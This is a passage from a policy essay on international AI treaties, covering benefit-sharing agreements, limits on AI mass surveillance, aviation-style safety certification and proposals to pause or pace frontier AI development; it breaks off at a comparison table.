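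The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend this to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Governments could not agree on the detailed rules and left them to an annex, which they planned to adopt in May 2026. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement needs sixty ratifications to take effect, so it is very unlikely to bind anyone before 2027. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

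Indonesia had something foreign companies needed. Countries without frontier AI can offer electricity, minerals, data and customers, as well as their own restraint. But few could win concessions from an American or Chinese developer on their own, so they would do better to bargain as a group.

### The agreements of 2026

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries among the founders. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and Xinhua reported that China was the first to ratify the treaty.

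China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the treaty commits the organisation to "shared benefits". Its council makes decisions and its secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The organisation's first priority is to help developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation. China's state broadcaster CCTV also said that joining would not put unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. The official accounts don't mention any duty to give anyone chips, models or money, or any limit that members must accept in return.

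So although the treaty is binding in form, it seems to oblige its members to do little beyond taking part. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, went much further. It would have given the organisation authority to monitor compliance with safety standards and to help transfer technology, which is closer to a real exchange. China may still share a good deal through the organisation, for its own reasons. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, discusses the treaty in the context of the rivalry between China and the United States, in which becoming the country that writes the world's rules for AI matters a good deal.

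A summit in Barbados issued the non-binding Bridgetown Call to Action on 23 November 2026. It urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, roughly the world's poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, called international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead.

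States could turn a shared computing pool into a binding scheme fairly easily. They would have to agree on who pays, how many hours of computing each country gets, and what the operators must refuse to run. Members could check that these terms are being followed from the operators' accounts and usage records.

### Incentives, rulers and dangerous uses

Companies may invest less if they expect to give away what they earn. A project that costs 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of earning 1,200 is worth 120 on average, so investors will fund it. If a treaty took 20 per cent of all earnings, the project would be worth 96 and investors would not fund it. If the treaty took 20 per cent only of earnings above 1,000, the project would be worth 116 and they would still fund it. A high threshold therefore limits the damage but doesn't remove it, because investors in risky projects rely on the rare huge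 success. Governments can avoid much of the problem by paying from general taxation, as they do for the Montreal fund.

Rulers may keep what their people were meant to get. Under the UN's oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, Saddam Hussein's government collected about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and illegal surcharges. A government could also use donated chips to watch its critics. Diagnostic services that clinics use directly and money sent straight to people's phones are harder to steal, but governments write treaties, and many will insist on handling the benefits themselves. A ruler who lives on foreign AI payments also needs taxpayers less, as in Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states.

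Sharing can also spread the capability that a treaty is meant to contain. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they felt threatened. States that wanted a bomb may have sought out such help, so the figures may exaggerate its effect, but the Indian case shows directly that help given for peaceful use can be used to build a nuclear device.

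AI makes this danger easier to manage in some ways, because a supplier can share what a model produces without sharing the model. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for health or farming. This will disappoint countries that want to build their own AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A monitored regional pool would partly meet that goal. Its members could train models for their own languages and crops, while its operators refused work on viruses.

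## Human rights and limits on AI surveillance

A government that receives chips or models for its clinics can also use them to watch its critics. Secret police have always had to choose whom to watch because watching takes staff. In 1989 the East German Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and even more informers in a country of 16 million, but it could closely follow only a fraction of the population.

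Cameras, phones and banks now collect far more data than the Stasi did, and governments lack the staff to review it all. Obedient AI can review it for a whole population. It also won't warn a suspect or talk to a journalist, as an officer with doubts might.

### The price of watching everyone

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, estimated what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one picture from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per picture (tokens are the units in which a model processes data) and a price of ten cents per million tokens. Each camera produces about 3.15 million pictures a year, so the yearly cost is:

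100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × $0.10 / 1 million ≈ $31.5 billion

Human guards would cost far more. If one guard can follow 20 screens, and covering a post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers, the job would take 21 million guards, or about one American worker in eight. At $40,000 each, they would cost $840 billion a year. Patel expects the AI's price to fall tenfold every year, which would bring his cost estimate down to about $300 million within two years.

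Analyzing text costs even less. If a government collected 10,000 tokens a day, roughly 7,500 words, of messages and searches from each of 340 million people, a model could read all of it at the same price for about $124 million a year. Older software could search for a banned word, but an essay in The Argument points out that language models also extract meaning, so they could find people planning a protest who never use the word.

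These figures leave out the cost of collecting the data and acting on the results, and ten cents per million tokens buys only a fairly weak model. Mistakes add to the cost. Suppose 10,000 people are planning violence, and the model flags 90 per cent of them but also one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 people correctly and about 340,000 wrongly. A careful police force would need a lot of investigators, or a better model, to tell them apart. A government that only wants to frighten its critics can tolerate the errors, because people who think someone may be reading their messages will often censor themselves.

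### What governments were doing in 2025 and 2026

Some of the best evidence on China comes from *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. It found that the state was developing, and in some cases testing, AI to monitor and control communication in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models handle such languages poorly because the market is small, so the state is paying for better ones. AI does much of the work of online censorship, but staffing is still a constraint. More than 100 job advertisements showed that companies still need people for political judgement.

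OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for tracking Uyghurs. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people travelled, without defining who was high-risk. OpenAI banned the user but could not confirm that anyone had built the system. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes an earlier case involving sales pitches for social media monitoring tools that ran on other companies' models, so one developer's refusal, or one model with good values, would not have stopped those tools.

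Democracies are also buying these tools. The US Department of Homeland Security listed more than 200 AI uses in January 2026, almost 40 per cent more than six months earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) added 24 uses, including tools for searching social media and phone data. Many of the listed uses may be harmless, but the American Immigration Council's *Mission Creep* reports that ICE officers have used facial recognition in the street to check the citizenship of teenagers without identity papers, and that one ICE app draws on over 200 million images.

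### When the state is the violator

The argument for binding law starts from the idea that every government must respect people's rights, whatever other governments do. A Uyghur's right to privacy, for example, doesn't depend on how Norway treats Norwegians. A country's own courts should normally protect that right, but they are least reliable when the state itself violates it. If they fail, the victim needs a law that the government cannot change alone.

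In China, the courts answer to the ruling party. American courts are independent, but Tech Policy Press quotes a complaint that ICE had probably violated more court orders in January 2026 than some agencies had in their entire existence. Most of those orders concerned detention, but ICE may also ignore court orders about data. Patel notes that the American constitution also gives little protection to data people have handed to a bank or phone company, although since 2018 the Supreme Court has required a warrant for long-term phone location records. STPP (2026), a University of Michigan policy programme, reports that members of Congress have challenged ICE's surveillance through bills and open letters, with little success.

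Surveillance also crosses borders. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology and say it wants to monitor minority languages in countries along its Belt and Road trade routes. Democracies watch foreigners too, and companies' promises often leave them out. According to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Anthropic lost a defence contract in a dispute over using its AI to watch American citizens and residents. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a defender of that deal says the two sides explicitly agreed to rule out "domestic mass surveillance", a term that does not cover people in other countries.

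### An unusual fit with the four questions

The danger clearly persists with obedient AI, since an obedient system will compile whatever list the police ask for. The question about borders is harder to answer, because most victims live under the government that watches them. If only harm to foreigners counted, much of this reason for international rules would fail. But that question was meant to exclude problems that a country can settle with its own laws, and people whose government is spying on them may have no way to change the law.

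Promises to limit AI surveillance also fail because the government making the promise benefits from breaking it, and other states rarely lose enough to retaliate. Competition between states isn't the cause, since Serbia doesn't fall behind Hungary by respecting its citizens' privacy. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, including China, adopted a recommendation that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation is not legally binding, and the Chinese programmes that Ryan and colleagues describe went ahead anyway.

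Even without a race, a government may have reason to bind itself to limits on AI surveillance. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Andrew Moravcsik found that new democracies were the strongest supporters of a binding European human rights convention after the Second World War. Their leaders wanted to make it harder for a future government to bring back dictatorship. A government that trusts itself with AI surveillance may have the same reason to bind its successors, especially because leaders could use these tools to hold on to power.

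### The law that already exists

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. More than 170 states are parties. The covenant's expert committee interprets "arbitrary" to include unreasonable interference even when national law allows it. But people can complain to the committee only about states that have accepted a separate protocol, and the committee's findings are not binding in the way a court's judgment is.

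China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it without accepting the complaints protocol, and declared that people cannot enforce the covenant directly in American courts. It also maintains that the covenant protects only people inside its territory, a position the committee disputes.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention applies duties of this kind specifically to AI. Its parties must ensure that public bodies respect privacy, equality and human dignity when they use AI. They must also assess risks, keep records that let people challenge important decisions, and provide a way to complain. The convention doesn't ban any uses of AI, but each party must consider whether some need a ban.

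The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect other international law. Governments often describe spying on critics as a matter of national security, so the national security exemption may remove much of the protection people need most. The convention covers companies that act for public bodies, but lets each party decide how to deal with other companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the convention's duties to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act.

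The convention is not yet in force. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. By late October 2026 only the European Union, which is not a member state, had ratified it. Even if four more ratifications had followed at once, the convention could not have bound anyone before February 2027.

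The EU's AI Act is stricter, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. It bans social scoring, using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need prior authorisation from a court or independent authority.

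But the AI Act is regional law, and it too exempts national security. It doesn't stop a European company from selling a foreign police force a system that is illegal in the EU, although separate EU rules require licences for some surveillance exports.

### The call for red lines

Journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people backed it at the launch, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, and later more than 300 did. They asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign lists mass surveillance and social scoring among its examples but endorses no specific prohibition. This probably made the call easier to sign, but diplomats still have to do the hardest drafting.

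With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement, though they are talking about AI more. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September call for international oversight of AI also included mandatory testing of frontier models. In November, the UN secretary-general requested a framework that is meant to keep humanity in control of AI, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). This framework would move the deadline to late 2027.

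Most of this recent diplomacy concerns how to test and control powerful models. Police can carry out surveillance with less advanced models that are well aligned, so governments could agree to all of that testing without restricting surveillance.

### Whether a new rule would add anything

Article 17 already binds states not to carry out arbitrary surveillance, but the word "arbitrary" is too imprecise to settle whether a government may use AI to analyse footage from every camera in a city. A new treaty might only repeat Article 17 unless it is more specific. Global Partners Digital (2026), a campaign group, accepts that states already have to respect privacy but still wants enforceable red lines.

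Courts can answer such questions, but slowly. Campaigners challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications at the European Court of Human Rights in 2013. In 2021 the court ruled that the system had lacked proper safeguards, but that bulk interception was not unlawful in itself.

States have made a broad right more precise before. The covenant already prohibited torture, but in 1984 states adopted a separate convention that defined it and required every party to make it a crime. A later protocol let international inspectors visit prisons. A protocol on AI surveillance could do something similar for Article 17 without creating a global regulator that might itself threaten privacy.

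The worst governments may refuse to accept binding rules, or accept them and then ignore them. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his rights, but Russia had already left the Council of Europe.

Research on older human rights treaties gives some support to this objection. Oona Hathaway, in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), compared the records of 166 countries over several decades. Countries that had ratified treaties often behaved no better than those that hadn't, and sometimes worse. She suggested that ratifying might relieve pressure on a government to change.

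Later studies are more encouraging. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that human rights monitors have become stricter, so raw scores hide progress. When he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the torture convention tended to have better records. Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties help most in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship, where people have both good reason and the ability to use them in court or in protests.

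In *HRC63*, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk (2026), named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia as places where digital surveillance is becoming a more powerful tool of repression. If Simmons is right, a treaty could do some good in Serbia, which has elections and an active protest movement, but very little in Myanmar under army rule. Serbia had not signed the Framework Convention by late October.

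In *Best Evidence* (2013), Yonatan Lupu found that the covenant improved respect for freedoms such as speech and religion, but not protection from abuses such as torture. He argued that this is because abuses such as torture are harder to prove. A prisoner may struggle to prove what happened in a cell, whereas everyone can see that a newspaper has closed. Digital surveillance is even easier to hide, since most victims never learn of it, so a treaty that only declared a right to be free of it would probably achieve little.

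Governments may also interpret a treaty's terms to suit themselves. Ryan and colleagues explain that in China "AI safety" includes protecting the political stability of the state, and that the country's rules require models to follow "core socialist values". A government with this definition could sign a treaty on safe AI and cite it when censoring critics. Similarly, a ban on surveillance "except against extremists" would have suited another user in OpenAI's October 2025 publication, who wanted to promote a tool for scanning social media for "extremist speech".

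A better rule would ban specific acts regardless of the government's purpose. For example, states could agree not to identify everyone who passes a camera, not to search a person's messages unless a judge has named that person, and not to make watch lists by religion or ethnic group. They could still look for one missing child with a court's permission.

To create the evidence that Lupu found lacking, the treaty should require police to publish a list of their AI systems, as the Department of Homeland Security does, and to attach a court order to every search. An independent auditor could then compare the number of searches with the number of court orders. If a police force ran two million face searches in a year in which judges approved 3,000, the auditor would know that something was wrong without seeing anyone's picture. Police could still run searches off the record, so the treaty should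 also protect employees who report such searches.

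## Common safety standards on the model of aviation

AI can also hurt people when the government using it respects their rights and nobody means any harm. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were heading for each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Each had a device that detects nearby aircraft and works out which should climb and which should descend. The devices told the cargo crew to descend and the Russian crew to climb, but a Swiss air traffic controller had told the Russian crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the device, so both planes descended and collided, killing 71 people.

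The devices had worked correctly, but German investigators found that international rules had not made clear enough whether pilots should follow the device or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for those rules, clarified in 2003 that the device takes priority. Although aircraft generally do what pilots tell them, states coordinate aviation more tightly than almost any other technology.

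### How the Chicago Convention works

Fifty-two states signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) in Chicago, and the International Civil Aviation Organization it created now has 193 members. The convention mainly expands what states can do, whereas treaties that ban or cap weapons restrict it. For example, a Kenyan airliner can land in Mumbai without Indian engineers first checking its design.

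The technical rules are in nineteen annexes, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* (2013) explains that states must conform to a "standard" but only have to try to conform to a "recommended practice". Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impractical may depart from it but must notify ICAO immediately.

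A state that uses this seemingly large loophole to set laxer rules can lose its right to have other countries accept its certificates for aircraft and crews. Article 33 obliges states to recognise one another's certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

ICAO audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but only states can ground them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards, and can keep a country's airlines out if the authorities don't. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand reformed its aviation authority and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

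Even so, compliance is patchy. In 2013 ICAO called states' reporting of differences between their rules and its standards "far from satisfactory", and 52 per cent of the states it had audited had no formal training programme for the staff involved. ICAO itself took an average of 22 months to publish some of the differences that states reported. According to ICAO, the average score for state oversight in 2025 was 69 per cent, and states were weakest at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections.

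### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that passengers worldwide faced a risk of death of about one in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was about one in 13.7 million, or 39 times lower. Recent figures from ICAO (2025) and its 2026 update are less steady:

| Scheduled commercial flights | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
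|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 66 | 95 | 85 |
| Accidents per million departures | 1.87 | 2.56 | 2.2 |
| Deaths | 72 | 296 | 387 |

The number of deaths in a single year is a poor measure of how safe flying was. Flight Safety Foundation notes that one Air India crash killed 260 people in 2025, even though the number of fatal accidents fell from ten to four that year.

It is hard to say how much of the long decline in deaths the convention caused, because jet engines, flight simulators and devices that warn of approaching terrain would probably have come without it, and there is no comparable world without the treaty. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, find that industry groups were key to making aviation safer. In 2025 airlines on the register of the industry's own audit scheme had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared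 with 2.55 for other airlines, though careful airlines may be more likely to apply. The convention probably helped good practices spread and gave states an agreed basis for refusing unsafe carriers, as they did with Thailand's.

### Reliability and interoperability

A system is reliable if it works as specified across the conditions it will meet, and interoperable if it works properly with other people's systems. Alignment guarantees neither property. An AI system that steers a ship may have no aims except its captain's and still fail to recognise a fishing boat in fog. Two such systems may each be reliable alone but still collide because one predicts that oncoming ships will turn right and the other predicts that they will turn left.

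Greater capability would help a system handle fog and work out what the other ship was doing, but a buyer would still need evidence that a particular system is good enough. Capable systems would also need a shared rule, which the Überlingen crews lacked despite being capable themselves.

### Why a common standard can enforce itself

Suppose countries A and B each choose between a common standard for ships' AI systems and their own national one. A's result comes first:

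| | B uses the common standard | B keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the common standard** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **A keeps its own** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B uses the common standard, A gets a payoff of 4 by using it too and only 2 by keeping its own. Neither country then has any reason to leave, so the standard needs no enforcement. But if both start with their own standards, neither gains by switching alone. If A thinks B will switch with probability *q*, its expected payoff from switching is 4*q* + (1 − *q*), so it should switch when *q* is above one third, where this exceeds the 2 it gets by keeping its own standard.

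Companies can often make their systems interoperable without a treaty. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software. Two of its main competitors, OpenAI and Google, announced support within five months, though no law required them to. Interoperability alone is therefore a weak reason for binding rules. Law can help countries settle on one standard when each prefers its own, but a conference might be enough.

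Safety checks are different because they cost money and outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has done them. Suppose the common standard also requires tests, and the 4 in the table already accounts for their cost. A country that secretly lets its companies skip the tests saves 1.5, but the extra accidents reduce each country's payoff by 1. The cheating country ends up with 4.5 and the honest one with 3. If both cheat, each gets 3.5. Each country does 0.5 better by cheating, whatever the other does, so the standard is no longer self-enforcing.

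Audits can restore the incentive to comply. If a country caught cheating loses recognition of its certificates, and this lowers its payoff by 2, a one-in-four chance of detection is enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Imperfect audits can work in aviation partly because a country loses so much when it is excluded. The same audits would fail for an AI standard if countries lost little by being excluded from it.

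The Boeing 737 MAX shows that cheating is a real danger. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after a faulty sensor reading led the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the FAA had by then let Boeing certify 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software. Other countries had relied on the FAA's work, but they could stop doing so, and China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

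### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes adapting this system to AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries after checking that each had adopted minimum standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would oversee the companies. That should make the proposal easier for leading AI states to accept, because international inspectors would not need to see their companies' secrets. A small state without its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

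In one version, each state would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Regulators would adjust the thresholds as algorithms improved.

Certified states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. This would put pressure on havens with lax rules. To get certified, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others, but these laws would punish violators unless governments acted to stop it. But the arrangement could collapse if one large market left.

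The import bar would also be hard to apply. Airport staff can see which country registered an aircraft, but customs officers can't see which AI model helped to design a bolt. The bar would work better for AI services and for machines that contain AI, because their sellers can name the model and an auditor can check it.

Trager and colleagues say certification would not strictly need a treaty, since states could rely on their own trade laws. But a treaty would make it harder for a government to drop the import ban when a powerful trading partner complained.

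Nobody has set up the organisation, but the idea has had some influence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) treats ICAO and its shipping counterpart as models but warns against simply copying them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the proposal, also co-led this work for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. The EU's AI Act is the nearest equivalent in force. Foreign companies must follow it to sell AI in Europe, but it does not certify other countries' regulators.

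### What leaders want and what standards exist

On 24 November 2026 António Guterres told the UN Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted the same for AI, with common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight.

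His argument doesn't depend on AI being hard to align, since medicines are regulated even though there is no risk of them disobeying. But his three examples, medicines, nuclear power and aviation, support different amounts of international law. National or regional authorities approve most medicines, and nuclear safety relies largely on national regulators and reviews by other states. Of the three, only aviation combines detailed worldwide standards with a duty to recognise foreign certificates.

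Some AI companies want common standards too. At a Security Council meeting in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for shared ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

Existing standards mostly concern how a company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, lets an auditor certify that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but not that any particular model is safe. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the technical standards meant to support the AI Act. Government AI institutes in several countries have tested models together, but they don't license models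 for sale.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) concludes that AI has no equivalent of an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. Audits are usually ad hoc, the seller often commissions them, and auditors' methods vary. A government asked to recognise a foreign AI certificate would not know exactly what the certificate showed about the system.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI failures can be much harder to notice than plane crashes, which leave wreckage and flight recorders to examine. If an AI system wrongly rejects one in fifty loan applicants, nobody may notice for years, and every copy may be making the same mistake. Investigators can only learn from failures that someone reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends borrowing two aviation practices: keeping incident reports separate from legal liability, so that people are less afraid to report, and having an independent body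 investigate. Even in aviation, some recent investigations were delayed, cut short or ended without a final report, and ICAO has since revised its guidance, according to Aviation News Online.

Aircraft also change slowly. The 737 first flew in 1967, and certifying a new type usually takes at least five years. By contrast, Anthropic went from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026. ICAO's 2013 draft policy would have allowed no more than one amendment to an annex each year, and states were already struggling to keep up with amendments. An AI standard revised that slowly might describe models that hardly anyone still used.

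Certifiers also understand aircraft software better than they understand AI. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's methods fail for AI systems because the systems' behaviour doesn't follow predictably from written requirements. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary flight software to the requirement it fulfils, but they can't do this for the billions of numbers in a trained model, so they have to rely on testing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what to test in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

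Aircraft makers want certification because airlines can't use an uncertified airliner, and passengers, who share the risk, would stay away if flying seemed dangerous. A chatbot's customers, however, may be quite happy with a model that helps a stranger attack somebody else, so market pressure does much less to prevent misuse than to prevent crashes. An aviation-style treaty also wouldn't cover armies, since the Chicago Convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft, and Trager and colleagues leave out military and intelligence AI too.

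### Which AI uses resemble aviation

AI in aircraft is the closest match to the aviation model. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Europe's aviation regulator is moving towards specific requirements for it. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention already forbids pilotless flights over another country without that country's permission. *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (ATC News, 2026) reports that ICAO's legal committee backed further work in October 2026 on how the convention applies to such aircraft, partly to avoid fragmented national rules. The American government rejects global governance of AI, but it belongs to ICAO, so this work can continue without a new AI treaty.

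Ships, cars and medical devices are fairly similar to aircraft. Their AI has a limited job, a regulator can require the maker to keep the tested version unchanged, and many failures leave a victim and a machine to examine. In 2020 states adopted a binding UN regulation on automated lane-keeping in cars, under an agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The United States is not a party to that agreement and lets carmakers certify themselves. Binding rules on safety tests and mutual recognition of approvals do fairly well on the four questions for machines like these.

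General-purpose models are much less like aircraft, because they change every few months and people use them for nearly everything. A treaty could still require states to report serious incidents in a common format and accept tests that follow an agreed method. But no one can test such a model well enough to certify it as safe, the way regulators certify an aircraft as airworthy. The comparison is weakest for open-weight models, because no one can take them out of use the way regulators grounded the 737 MAX.

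## Whether these reasons support the same treaty as pessimism does

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash and let it fly again once Boeing had changed the software. Pessimists think nobody could manage superintelligence this way, because the first failure might kill everyone. They want a treaty that stops companies and governments from building it, and Scher and colleagues have written a detailed draft. An optimist who accepts other reasons for binding rules could accept several parts of the draft, but would have little reason to accept its central ban.

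### What a halt would involve

The draft limits how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | The developer needs no permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, shows its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and gets written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model |
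| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Nobody may do the training |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ceiling is below what developers had used by 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low on purpose because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous.

Governments could enforce these limits only if they knew where the chips were. Under the draft, states would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility, or to declare its existing location. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster of that size is too slow to be much use for a forbidden run.

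A ceiling on training would not work for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling in three years would match one that takes 27 times as many operations today. The draft therefore restricts research on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, and forbids parties to fund, teach or publish the most dangerous of this research. Work on medical diagnosis or drug discovery could continue.

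A state that suspected a secret project could ask for an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But an executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, which would leave the other relying on spies and whistleblowers. If sanctions and other pressure failed, a party could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

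The treaty would have no expiry date. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and there are strong controls on misuse. They think building that record could take decades. Even if alignment were solved quickly, they argue, leaders would need at least some years to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power.

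This argument supports a shorter pause, but only where the extra time would help. A few years might be enough to get gene suppliers to screen their orders. A pause would do little for people whose government reads their messages, because the government can already do that with existing models.

### A law that slows developers down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes an American law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

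- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine models and can block their release or further training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above certain levels of capability cannot go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

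The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14. A company that trained four such models a year would keep its newest one out of this research for 56 days a year under the voluntary rule, and for 240 to 360 under the law. It could still use its older models, but the legal wait would slow it considerably. A company can hardly accept that much delay unless its rivals do too. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that even a six-week delay is very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

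*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists misuse and economic disruption alongside loss of control, so its case does not rest only on pessimism about alignment. Most of the outline would still make sense if AI were easy to align. Testers would check whether models help with viruses and hacking, and evaluators inside a company could notice if its executives were keeping a model for themselves. The waiting period would lose its main purpose, but it would still slow a company or country that was pulling ahead of the rest.

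An American law would not slow developers in China. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping chip export controls, which would preserve much of the American lead. China might reasonably ask why it should accept the same waiting periods with fewer chips.

### The rules side by side

| Reason or proposal | What the rule limits or requires | Who must join | How others check | How long it lasts | Effect on the leading state |
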